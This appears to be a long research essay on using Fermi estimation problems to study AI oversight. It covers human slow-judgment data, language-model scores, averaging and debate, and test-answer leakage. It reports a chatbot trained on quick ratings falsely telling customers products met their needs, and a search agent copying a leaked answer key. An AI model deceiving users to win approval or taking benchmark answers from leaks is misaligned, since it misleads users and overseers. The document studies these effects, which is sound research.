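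Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project to distillation, which means training a fast model to imitate a slower process. The slower process could be one person thinking for hours or, eventually, a tree of workers like the one in Ought's thought experiment.

Newer experiments support the worry about quick ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from customers simulated by another language model. When the customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their purchases got worse. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed. When the customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, both satisfaction and purchases improved.

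Much less evidence comes from real users. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their chatbot conversations and collected 71 follow-up ratings after related events, such as a booking confirmation. When people changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them.

### The Fermi comparison task

Participants in the Oxford and Ought study judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. Some questions were simple, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others combined unrelated quantities:

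- Is the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1.45, less than 15,000,000?
- Is the weight in pounds of $600 worth of quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, less than 328,000,000?

The angle is 142.5 degrees and Moscow has about 12.5 million people, so the first product is about 1.8 billion and the answer is no. Few participants would have needed to work out the angle, because anyone who knows that Moscow has more than 10 million people only has to see that the angle is bigger than a degree or two.

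The second question is harder. The quarters weigh about 30 pounds and Canada covers about 3.9 million square miles, so the product is about 116 million and the answer is yes. An estimate three times too high would give the wrong answer.

Participants had 15 seconds to enter a probability that the statement was true. They then had up to 60 more seconds to change it, and after that up to 180 more. They could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds. They could not look anything up. In a companion task, they had a search engine and up to eight minutes to judge whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true.

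The researchers had paid people in a pilot study, but found it hard to design a payment that encouraged honest effort without encouraging people to look up the answers. For the main study, they used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to improve their probability judgments. Ought offered the volunteers feedback on their accuracy and on their calibration, meaning whether things they called 90 per cent likely were true about 90 per cent of the time.

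The Fermi data consists of 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions. A third of the judgments are slow, or only about 2.6 per question. The median participant answered five questions. Evans and colleagues give the mean as 12.9, although their totals imply about ten. The questions and responses are public in the project's code repository, also called *Predicting Slow Judgments*, along with a script for generating more questions.

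### Scoring a probability, and what a yes or no leaves out

The score for each judgment was its squared error:

squared error = (p − o)²

Here p is the participant's probability, and o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false. Someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

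Like the interval score, squared error is proper. Someone who believes that a statement is 80 per cent likely has an expected error of 0.16 if they answer 80 per cent, 0.20 if they answer 100 per cent, and 0.25 if they answer 50 per cent.

A yes-or-no comparison loses much of the information in a numerical estimate. On the question about quarters and Canada, someone who estimated the product at 1 million would be off by two orders of magnitude but would confidently answer correctly. Someone who estimated it at 350 million would be off by only half an order of magnitude but would answer incorrectly. Researchers who see only the answers cannot calculate either person's log error.

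Asking for a probability recovers some of this information, but it mixes up two things: the person's estimate and how sure they are of it. Suppose someone's beliefs follow a bell curve on a log scale, with median m and spread s. Their probability that the quantity is below a threshold T is then:

p = Φ((log₁₀T − log₁₀m) / s)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a threshold of 328 million, a person with a median of 100 million and a spread of 0.5 would say 85 per cent, and so would a person with a median of 30 million and a spread of 1.0. The second person's estimate is less than a third of the first's, and they are much less sure of it. Asking each person about several thresholds could distinguish the two people, but asking for an estimate and a range would be quicker.

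The format does have advantages, because answers given as probabilities cannot be off by 142 orders of magnitude or lose points for being in litres instead of cubic metres.

### Slow judgments were better, but not by much

People often began at 50 per cent and became more confident, in one direction or the other, when they had more time. They were less likely to change answers they were already confident about. Slow judgments were more accurate on average than quick ones, but Evans and colleagues had hoped for a larger difference.

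The pilot suggests that extra time might not improve the score much because it also makes people more confident. It had 250 paid participants and 500 questions for each task, with time limits of 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds on the Fermi questions. The share of Fermi answers on the right side of 50 per cent rose from 59 per cent for the quickest judgments to 79 per cent for the slowest. But Evans reports that squared error fell only for the more accurate participants, because participants also became much more confident. Someone who switches from always saying 50 per cent to always saying 0 or 100 per cent, and is right 70 per cent of the time, raises their squared error from 0.25 to 0.30.

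The design may also have kept people's judgments similar, because they gave all three judgments on a question in a row and could leave their earlier answer unchanged. Giving different people different amounts of time would avoid this but would need many more participants.

Differences in skill were hard to tell from luck. Evans and colleagues randomly divided the data in half, ranked people by their scores on one half and checked how they did on the other. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of people were all equally accurate.

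This isn't surprising, because the median participant answered only five questions. If a well-calibrated person says 80 per cent (or 20 per cent) every time and is right on four of five questions, their average squared error is 0.16. If they were right on only three, it would be 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50 per cent throughout.

### How well algorithms predicted the slow judgments

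The researchers tested several standard algorithms on held-back slow judgments. The error is the squared difference between the algorithm's prediction and the probability the person gave, whether or not the person was right. If someone ended on 90 per cent and the algorithm predicted 60 per cent, the error is 0.09. Always predicting 50 per cent has an average error of 0.138 by this measure, whereas a participant who always said 50 per cent scored 0.25 against the truth.

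To imitate a cheaper dataset, they also removed most of the slow judgments from the training data:

| Prediction method | All slow judgments in training | About 10% kept | About 3% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Collaborative filtering, matrix method | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Collaborative filtering, nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
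| Collaborative filtering, neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Average response, given the true answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| The true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's film ratings from those of people with similar tastes. With all the training data, it did worse than a regression that ignored who had answered and the question's wording. The regression's mean squared error of 0.098 was 29 per cent lower than that from always predicting 50 per cent. Its root-mean-square error was about 31 percentage points instead of 37. Evans and colleagues took the success of such a simple method as more evidence that the dataset was unsuitable. The method is also no use for a question that nobody has answered yet.

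Removing about 97 per cent of the slow judgments raised the regression's error only to 0.114. This looks encouraging for the plan to use quick judgments in place of slow ones, but that is easy to do when the two barely differ. A task on which people often changed their minds would be a much better test.

Knowing the true answers was not enough to predict people's judgments either. Predicting that everyone would give the true answer with full confidence was less accurate than predicting 50 per cent, because people were often unsure or wrong.

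### Which faults come from Fermi problems

Evans and colleagues recommended a task that needs more thinking and research, so that slow judgments differ more from quick ones. They also wanted a little extra work to produce slightly better answers, since people are reluctant to keep working when it is unlikely to help. They suggested collecting many more answers per person and reducing noise by adding practice questions and removing ambiguous ones.

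The researchers also wanted richer answers. Participants had only 20 probabilities to choose from, and many questions were so easy that people chose 95 to 100 per cent, or so hard that they chose 50 to 55 per cent. A number, a choice among many categories or a written review would give an algorithm more information but would also be harder to predict.

I think most of these faults come from the study's design and could be fixed without giving up Fermi problems. An ordinary Fermi problem has a numerical answer, and the researchers lost that information by turning the problem into a comparison. Extra work can also improve a numerical answer, because a person can refine the least certain part or try a second way of splitting the problem. More answers per person would help with any kind of question.

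The way the researchers combined quantities was also a design fault. A script generated the pilot's Fermi questions. One example in the slides starts with the production budget of *The Force Awakens* in millions of dollars, subtracts the value of three dimes and two pennies in cents, subtracts the top speed of a horsefly, and asks whether the result is less than 1343. No film has cost $1.3 billion, and the other two quantities only lower the total, so the answer is obvious within seconds and more time cannot improve it.

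Questions like this are also poorly suited to research on splitting, because their wording already shows participants how to split them. People also can't use common sense to spot a bad answer, as they can with an estimate of a billion new cars a year, because nobody has a sense of how big Moscow's population times a clock angle should be.

Two limits come from Fermi problems themselves. One is that more thinking eventually stops improving the estimate. A person who has used everything they know about the drive from London to Amsterdam will gain little from another hour without a map. Letting people do research would make the extra hour useful, but on many questions they would just look up the answer.

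The other limit is that Fermi problems have factual answers, while Evans was ultimately interested in slow judgments that depend on people's preferences. The team tried to collect such judgments by asking machine learning researchers how useful particular papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. A Fermi problem could cover part of this kind of judgment, for example how many hours a paper's method would save, but not whether the work is worth doing.

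## What language models do with Fermi problems

In 2021, the first language model tested on RealFP scored slightly worse than someone who answers 1,000 to every question. The result doesn't show what current models can do, but it is still useful for research on splitting because Kalyan and colleagues compared the model's direct answers with answers calculated from programs it wrote.

### Direct answers and programs in 2021

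The model was T5, which Kalyan and colleagues fine-tuned on RealFP, SynthFP or both. They varied how much help it got. These are the best average fp_scores of the three versions on RealFP's test questions:

| What T5 received | Direct answer | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question and the facts in the worked solution | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| The question and 20 facts, most of them irrelevant | 0.17 | 0.23 |
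| The question only | 0.21 | 0.04 |

T5's programs scored twice as high as its direct answers when it had the right facts, and far lower when it had only the question. In the school-water question, for example, the supplied facts include the numbers 7, 18 and 516, so T5 only has to write that they should be multiplied, and a computer does the arithmetic. To answer directly, T5 has to produce something close to 65,016 by itself.

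When T5 was given only the question, it had to generate the sub-questions and the facts as well. For the number of cigarettes ever smoked, it wrote that people in the US smoke about 10 cigarettes a year, multiplied this by another 10, and got 100, while the answer key gives about 10¹⁵.

For the version of T5 trained on both sets, the share of programs that ran was 76 per cent in both the easiest and the hardest condition, so broken programs do not explain the difference. Among the programs that ran, the average score was about 0.47 with the facts and 0.05 without them.

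The direct answers did not depend on the facts in the same way. Their score of 0.21 is about what a constant answer gets, so T5 could have reached it by learning which numbers are typical. A program that multiplies two badly wrong facts, by contrast, can produce an answer far outside the typical range.

### Scores since then

Newer models do much better with only the question:

| Model | Average fp_score on RealFP |
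| --- | --- |
| T5, direct answers (2021) | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.44 to 0.47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Frontier model, unnamed (May 2026) | 0.61 |

The three middle rows come from Liu and colleagues, who tried prompts with different amounts of detail. More detail raised GPT-4's score from 0.466 to 0.500 but affected the other two models' scores less consistently.

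Some of these averages are probably too low. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort the questions into "standard" ones, which are clear and concise, and "specific" ones, which are not. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.511 on the standard questions, 0.467 on the specific ones and 0.466 overall, but an overall average cannot be lower than the averages for both groups. For GPT-4 and Llama 3, the overall score is almost identical to the score on specific questions at every level of detail, so the overall score seems to leave out the standard questions. Including them would raise these scores by 0.02 to 0.05 and put GPT-4's best at about 0.53.

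The newest score is from Sentinel, which asked a frontier model each question once and had it show its reasoning. The median score was 0.737, equivalent to an error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six. Part of this error comes from the questions and the answer key, since no model can reliably infer which bucket an annotator had in mind.

The model did worst on questions with answers below 1, where its average score was 0.39, compared with 0.67 for answers between 1 and 1,000. Some of this gap could be due to format, since a model that answers 3, meaning 3 per cent, loses two-thirds of a point when the key has 0.03.

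The model scored about the same on questions with short and long worked solutions, averaging 0.608 when the solution had at most two steps and 0.602 when it had five or more. If errors accumulate with each factor, scores should be lower on the longer ones. However, only 49 questions have five or more steps, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the model may have split the questions into different steps than the annotators did.

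There is less evidence about the Science Olympiad questions. Abate (2025), in *Beyond Guesswork*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking gave the right power of ten on about 60 per cent of 158 questions and was within one power of ten on about 93 per cent. GPT-4o did slightly worse. Three styles of prompt, ranging from a plain request to split the problem into parts to instructions for a Bayesian analysis, made little difference to either model. The source is weak because it is a company blog post written by the company's own AI agent. Two of the three prompts also include a wrong conversion, giving 25,000 as 10⁵ when the nearest power of ten is 10⁴.

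Frontier models do worse on some other kinds of estimate. Renda and colleagues asked them for statistics chosen to be absent from their training data, and the models' estimates were often no better than ones based on a handful of data points.

### Why thirty attempts are worth little more than one

A researcher could try to improve a model's estimate by asking it the same question many times and averaging the answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested how well this works by collecting 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 RealFP questions. Most models answered each question about 350 times. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and 11 had fewer than 15 billion.

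These models were much weaker than the frontier model that Sentinel tested. A single attempt was within half an order of magnitude of the answer on 12 to 34 per cent of questions, depending on the model, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63 per cent. The best was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

Fortuna and Bertalanič divide the log error of each attempt into three parts:

log error = μ + c + u

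The model's overall bias, μ, is its average error across all questions. The term c is how much its average error on this question differs from μ. The residual, u, is how much the error on this attempt differs from the model's average error on the question.

For example, suppose a model's estimates are 0.4 orders of magnitude too high overall, and its estimates of the school's weekly water use average 650,000 litres, ten times the figure in the key. An attempt that gives 1.3 million litres has a log error of +1.3, of which 0.4 is overall bias, 0.6 is specific to the question and 0.3 is specific to the attempt.

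The first two parts add up to the item-level error, the model's average error on the question, which is +1.0 in this example. Every attempt shares this error, so averaging the logarithms of many attempts shrinks the residual towards zero but leaves the item-level error unchanged. With enough attempts, the average would settle at 650,000 litres.

To see how much averaging can help, let A be the variance of the item-level error across questions, and B the average variance of attempts at the same question. The share of the total variance that comes from item-level error is then:

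ρ = A / (A + B)

The average of N attempts has a variance of A + B/N. The number of fully independent attempts that would give the same variance is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation formula for products also applies to an average. The median value of ρ across the 15 models was 0.906, so thirty attempts are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.906, also about 1.1.

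| Source of the thirty attempts | ρ | Independent attempts they are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, RealFP | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| One model, Science Olympiad | 0.887 | 1.12 |
| One model, Guesstimate | 0.763 | 1.3 |
| Thirty different models, RealFP | 0.591 | 1.65 |

The measured benefit was just as small. Teams of thirty attempts had a median of 1.7 per cent less error than single attempts, and the largest improvement for any model was 5.4 per cent. Without item-level error, the same teams would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 per cent. For gpt-oss-20b, the average error (with each error capped at five orders of magnitude) fell from 1.69 orders of magnitude to 1.60, but would have fallen to 0.41 without item-level error.

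Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no correlation between a team's attempts at the same question after subtracting the average error on that question. The attempts were independent of each other, but they centered on the wrong number.

A wrong fact can cause this. On Sentinel's question about the Grand Canyon, a model used a figure for concrete that was about right for cement. If the model uses the same wrong figure every time, all its estimates will be too low.

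Errors in the answer key also count as item-level error, because they affect every attempt at a question equally. Removing the questions flagged by the label audit reduced the models' average shared error per question by only about 5 per cent, but the audit could not catch every faulty question. An unknown part of the 0.906 therefore reflects faults in RealFP.

In experiments on splitting, researchers with a fixed budget should use more questions instead of more attempts, since ten attempts at each of 50 questions give little more information about a model's average error than one attempt at each. They should also not treat agreement between attempts as a sign of accuracy. In teams of five, the middle half of the answers typically spanned 0.2 orders of magnitude, while the average error was about 2.3. A range based on that spread would be far too narrow, as were the ranges that models gave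 in the tests by Epstein and colleagues.

### The pull towards a million

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover typically at about 2 million. The trend line for Qwen2.5 72B, one of the more accurate models, is about 20 times too high when the true answer is 100 and about 40 times too low when it is 10 billion.

The pull toward typical values is not easy to correct. An estimator who knows little about a question does well to stay near those values, for the same reason that a constant answer of 1,000 is more accurate than a wild guess. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight-line correction on some of the questions and applied it to the rest. The best correction moved the estimates even closer together. It removed the overall bias, which reduced the error of single attempts by a median of 2.7 per cent, but left the variation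 in item-level error almost unchanged.

The general pull explains only about 17 per cent of that variation. Most of the rest is specific to particular questions, and different models tend to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors on individual questions was about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme questions. Ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys or training on similar text could cause this.

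### Debate and mixed teams

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models in a team read each other's answers and revise their own, twice. In teams of five copies of the same model, this removed 93 per cent of the disagreement. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended with exactly the same number on at least half of the questions.

Averaging and debate hardly improved accuracy. The average error was 2.28 orders of magnitude for one attempt, 2.25 for the average of five and 2.23 after the debate, which generated fifteen times as much text as a single attempt. The variation in error across individual questions stayed the same.

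Even that small gain did not depend on the discussion. In a second set of runs, models improved by 0.029 orders of magnitude when they revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, and by 0.021 when they saw their teammates' answers. Disagreement within teams grew when models revised alone and nearly disappeared when they saw each other's answers. An overseer who saw only the final answers would therefore have much more reason to trust the teams that shared answers, although they were no more accurate.

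The software fault that misread scientific notation also affected the debates. In 22.5 per cent of these teams, at least one model received a teammate's answer with the wrong value. Leaving those teams out did not change the results.

Mixing models helped more. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than the average for teams of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model, gpt-oss-20b.

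### Having models list the factors

Two of the experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič bear directly on splitting. They are easier to interpret knowing how the models answered in the ordinary condition. The prompts told the models to write the final answer first and their reasoning afterwards. Because a language model writes its text in order, a model with its thinking mode off had to produce a number before writing down any factors. Most of the 2.51 million answers are therefore closer to direct guesses than to worked estimates.

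The wording of the prompt still affected accuracy. Six models were given both an original prompt and a revised one with instructions to break the quantity into a short chain of factors. Their error was 0.20 orders of magnitude lower with the revised prompt. The reduction was nearly 0.4 for two of the weakest models and too small to distinguish from zero for the two largest. The revised prompt also included a warning about dropping a factor of ten, so the improvement may have had little to do with breaking the quantity into factors.

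In the factor-listing experiment, the models wrote the factors and a program then multiplied them. The average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.72), and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent. If arithmetic had been the problem, this method should have helped.

Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the models chose the wrong factors, which correct arithmetic cannot fix. They add that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than one wrong guess. The rise in the standard deviation between answers to the same question, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 3.3, supports this. T5 had the same problem in 2021, when its programs did much worse than its direct answers unless it had the right facts.

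People in the 1975 decomposition experiment, by contrast, made far fewer huge errors when they answered the tobacco question in parts. But the researchers had chosen those parts, while these models had to choose their own, which was evidently not trivial for them.

The experiment was not a fair test of careful splitting, though, because the required format made the models start with a line of numbers joined by multiplication and division signs, without words or units. They explained what each number stood for only afterwards. A person who had to write "516 × 18 × 7" before thinking about schools or students might also do badly. A better test would have the model name each factor, estimate it, and then pass the numbers to the calculator.

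Adding a list of reference values, such as the world's population and the density of water, made the factor-listing results another 0.28 orders of magnitude worse. The prompt included an instruction to use these values "when applicable", and the models may have used them where they did not apply. T5's programs also scored lower when irrelevant facts accompanied the right ones.

The other experiment gave the models in a team different templates for solving the problem:

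- multiply a chain of factors
- start from a similar quantity and adjust it
- set a lower and an upper bound and take the geometric middle
- write an equation whose units match the answer, then fill in the numbers
- use only quantities that are known or can be bounded, and restructure the estimate to avoid any others

Team error fell by 0.10 orders of magnitude, or 4.6 per cent, with a p-value of 0.022. But this was one of six planned comparisons, and after correcting for that the p-value was 0.089, which is not significant by the usual standard. Even if the gain were real, it would be weak evidence for splitting problems into factors, because the model is told not to list factors in the template about similar quantities and does not have to list any in the one about bounds.

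These results don't show how a frontier model would do, because Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no closed models, kept thinking modes off and limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. They excluded a sixteenth model, built to reason at length, because it reached that limit on most questions. A model allowed longer responses could notice an implausible product and try breaking the problem down differently, which might reduce the item-level error itself. Fortuna and Bertalanič also suggest letting models look up a reference value for each factor. A few hundred questions with five attempts each would be enough for a good estimate of ρ for a reasoning model.

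### When the median of many attempts helps

Chuang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about repeated attempts. They asked ten models the Guesstimate questions about marbles, sweets and coins, took the median of thirty answers, and compared it with a single answer given with randomness turned off. They measured error as the difference between the estimate and the true answer, divided by the true answer, so an estimate 11 times too high has an error of 10. The results for four of the models were:

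| Model | Average error, one answer | Average error, median of thirty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 1,593 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The median of people's answers had an error of 0.57. GPT-4 barely improved, and its error of 1.00 is what a model would get by answering zero every time. The weaker models improved a great deal.

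Much of the contrast with RealFP comes from how Chuang and colleagues measured error. Without logarithms, a few absurd answers can dominate an average. If a model answered 14 of the 15 questions perfectly and was 24,000 times too high on the other, its average error would be about 1,600. On a log scale, its average error would be about 0.3 orders of magnitude. Taking the median of many attempts is very good at removing absurd answers, as long as they are in the minority.

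The attempts also varied more. Averaging helps when the error that varies between attempts is large compared with the error they share on a question, and weak models answering questions about marbles can give very different numbers each time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same when they gave the Guesstimate questions to 14 of their models. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation between attempts (ρ) was only 0.19 on this set, so thirty attempts were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones and reduced the error by 21.7 per cent. But the median improvement across the models was only 2.1 per cent.

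Two other differences matter less. Chuang and colleagues used a higher temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and took the median instead of the geometric mean. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature to the same level for four models on RealFP, team error changed by about 1 per cent at most. Using the median did not give large gains there either.

Two studies found errors of similar size for 7B Mistral models. Chuang and colleagues took the median of thirty answers and still had an average error of 26.6, the same as if every answer were about 28 times the true value. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that their model overestimated by an average of 1.53 orders of magnitude on these questions, or a factor of about 34. Taking the median had removed the most extreme answers but left roughly the error that all the attempts shared.

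## Answers that can be looked up or remembered

One of the questions in the Buenos Aires studies was how many episodes of *Friends* there are. Anyone with a search engine can find the answer, which is 236. If workers split that question into parts but some of them already know the answer or look it up, their scores provide little evidence about how well splitting works.

Answers that workers look up or remember can bias an experiment in either direction. Suppose direct guesses are off by 1.0 orders of magnitude on average, and guesses made by splitting the question into parts are off by 0.7. If workers in both groups find the exact answers to a fifth of the questions, the average errors fall to 0.80 and 0.56, and the measured benefit of splitting shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24. Now suppose splitting makes no difference, but only the workers who split questions have a search engine. If they come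 across the exact answers to a fifth of the questions, their average error falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and splitting seems to help.

The answer to a root question can leak in three ways:

- A worker searches for the question and finds somebody's answer.
- A model remembers the question and its answer from training. The question about Chicago's piano tuners is a likely case, because many books and websites give a worked solution.
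- A worker knows the quantity itself, such as the number of *Friends* episodes, without having seen the question before.

### People who look up the answers

Evans and colleagues told participants not to look up quantities but had no good way to enforce this online. Payment made enforcement harder in their pilot study, which used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

Their scoring rule helps explain why. Always answering 50 per cent gives a squared error of 0.25, honest and well-calibrated answers of 80 per cent average 0.16, and looking up every answer gives 0. If the bonus is proportional to how far the error falls below 0.25, cheating earns nearly three times as much as honest work. A flat fee removes the incentive to cheat, but it also removes the incentive to think about the answers.

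The volunteers in the main study had less reason to cheat, since it would only have spoiled the feedback on their judgment. Cheating could also have distorted the comparison between quick and slow judgments, because fifteen seconds is barely enough time to look anything up, while the four minutes that followed were plenty. The small difference between quick and slow judgments is weak evidence that few volunteers cheated.

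### What models remember

RealFP's questions, answers and worked solutions have been public since 2021 in a repository created by Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021). The repository also contains the scoring code and a model fine-tuned on the questions. Any language model trained on web text since then may have had the answers in its training data.

The models tested so far do not seem to have memorised the whole answer key. Sentinel's frontier model had a median score of 0.737 in May 2026, and a model that had memorised the key would have scored close to 1. The models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's label audit also did not reproduce the 29 suspect answers, as they would have if they had memorised them. Neither result rules out that a model has memorised the answers to some of the other questions.

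The evidence that models remember answers is clearer on other test sets. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a widely copied set of multiple-choice exam questions, and then reworded the questions. When the new wording referred to things only indirectly, average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points in both law and ethics, the two subjects with the largest drops. Some of the drop may be because indirect questions are harder to understand.

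Models can also know an answer without having seen the question. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), models answered questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research problems, without any search tools. The best, MiniMax M2.5, got 44.5 per cent right in at least one of four attempts. On new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2 per cent. Keeping test questions out of the training data would not fully prevent this, because models can learn the underlying facts elsewhere.

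Fermi problems offer some protection against remembered answers. Nobody counts the world's ants or the jelly beans in a typical bucket, so a model cannot remember the true figure. But it can remember somebody's estimate, and if the answer key came from the same estimate, the model will score well.

### What search agents find

A model with web access can also find the answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3 per cent of the questions, the agents found a copy of the set with its answers on Hugging Face. In one case an agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15 per cent.

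Older question sets can leak much more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that an agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams. They also gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from another medical set, MedQA. For 60 of them, it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer.

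However, a leak does not always change the result. Gemini scored 99 per cent on those 100 questions with search and 97 per cent without it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, it flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still answered eight correctly, and its overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

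Restricting search to reputable sources does not reliably help either. Valyu, one of the agents Wang and colleagues tested, seemed to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. It found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78 per cent on a set whose questions came from PubMed articles. RealFP has the same weakness because many of its questions came from websites, including Reddit's estimation forum. Blocking the dataset's own pages would leave the original discussions searchable.

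### Questions without a published answer

Researchers can avoid some leaks by writing new questions, but every method has a cost:

| Defence | What can still leak | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply unrelated quantities | Each quantity separately | The wording gives away the split |
| Put new objects into a template | Facts about familiar objects | One solution shows how to split the rest |
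| Ask for fresh statistics | The figure, once published | The questions expire |
| Invent a scenario | The facts it depends on | Little may be left except arithmetic |
| Filter a public dataset at random | The answer, if workers can get the data | The questions may not split naturally |
| Measure something new or private | Nothing until somebody publishes it | Labour, and a key that outsiders cannot check |
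| Work without search | Anything the worker remembers | Less like real oversight |

A participant in the Oxford and Ought study could have looked up the population of Moscow and calculated a clock angle well within the time limit, although probably no website lists the product of the two.

Generating questions from templates does not always stop a model from answering them from memory. Kalyan and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on SynthFP and then gave it new questions from the same templates, without any supporting facts. Its direct answers scored an average of 0.84, compared with 0.13 on RealFP. SynthFP reuses the same 500 or so objects, so T5 had probably learned many of their sizes and weights from the training questions. To prevent this, a researcher needs new objects as well as new combinations.

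Fresh statistics work only for models trained before the figures were published. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their questions about 2024 and suggest replacing them as new data becomes available. Checking the questions can also take a lot of time. For LiveBrowseComp, three people tried to solve each question, and the researchers discarded it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. If each person spent at least 30 minutes on each of the 335 remaining questions, this check alone took at least 500 hours.

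When a question uses an invented scenario, a familiar fact may not be enough to answer it. For example, Kalyan and colleagues ask how far away the Sun would be if the Earth and the Moon were at opposite ends of a school oval. The Sun is about 390 times as far from the Earth as the Moon is, so for a 150-metre oval the answer is about 58 kilometres. A worker who looks up the distances to the Sun and the Moon then needs only a simple calculation.

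Renda and colleagues apply random filters to existing datasets to avoid collecting new data, which they call costly and time-consuming. For example, they ask for the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Probably no one has published that number. But almost any large group of adults has an average weight between 50 and 120 kilograms, so splitting the question into parts could hardly improve on a direct guess of 80, which would be off by at most about 0.2 orders of magnitude.

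New measurements are the best protection. The Guesstimate set needed only 45 counts. A researcher could also ask a school for last week's water-meter reading and tell workers how many students it has, which would also fix the ambiguity in RealFP's version of the question. If such a set is kept private, though, outsiders can't find its mistakes, as they did for many of RealFP's.

### Blocking the root answer but not the leaves

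Running a model without search is simple, but it makes the test less realistic. Someone overseeing an AI system could look up many of the small facts in a safety assessment, but not whether its conclusion is right. Researchers can imitate this by blocking the answer to the root question while letting workers search for answers to the leaf questions.

*Reasoning in language models, and stochastic Fermi estimation* builds questions from official American labour statistics, such as how many plumbers there are in Oregon. The page gives two facts: Oregon has 1,806,950 workers, and 0.30 per cent of American workers are plumbers. Multiplying them gives about 5,400. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes the number of plumbers in each state, so a researcher would block that figure and allow the other two.

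With both leaves looked up, almost all the remaining error comes from the tree. This tree assumes that plumbers are as common in Oregon as in the rest of the country. If they were actually 20 per cent more common, the estimate would be 17 per cent too low. Another worker might multiply the number of homes by the repairs each one needs in a year, then divide by the repairs a plumber can do in a year. The number of homes is easy to find, but the number of repairs is not, and this second tree leaves out plumbers who work on new buildings.

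Allowing search moves the difficulty from guessing the values to choosing the factors. That may be an advantage for oversight research, since Fortuna and Bertalanič blamed the choice of factors for the poor results of their factor-listing experiment. They have not yet tested letting models look up a value for each factor.

Keeping the root answer out of the leaf searches is the hard part. A worker looking for the national share of plumbers could easily land on a page that also gives the number in each state. Finding the number of plumbers per thousand jobs in Oregon would be just as bad, because the worker could use it and the state's total jobs to calculate the blocked answer.

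Search filters are not reliable enough to prevent this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in forecasting tests, where researchers use Google's date filter to hide how events turned out. For 41 per cent of 393 questions, the filtered searches returned at least one page that revealed the answer. In one case, a list of related articles beside a 2016 article about North Korea mentioned a missile launch from December 2023.

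El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved copies of web pages instead of live search. For a Fermi experiment, a researcher could save the pages needed for several ways of splitting the question and remove any that reveal the root answer. This takes work, and it favours the splits the researcher thought of.

Another option is to let only some workers search. One worker sees the root question and splits it without search, and the others each see one leaf and can search for it. The leaf workers do not know the root question, so they cannot search for it and have no reason to report the number of plumbers in Oregon if they come across it. This does not help if the worker who splits the question remembers the answer.

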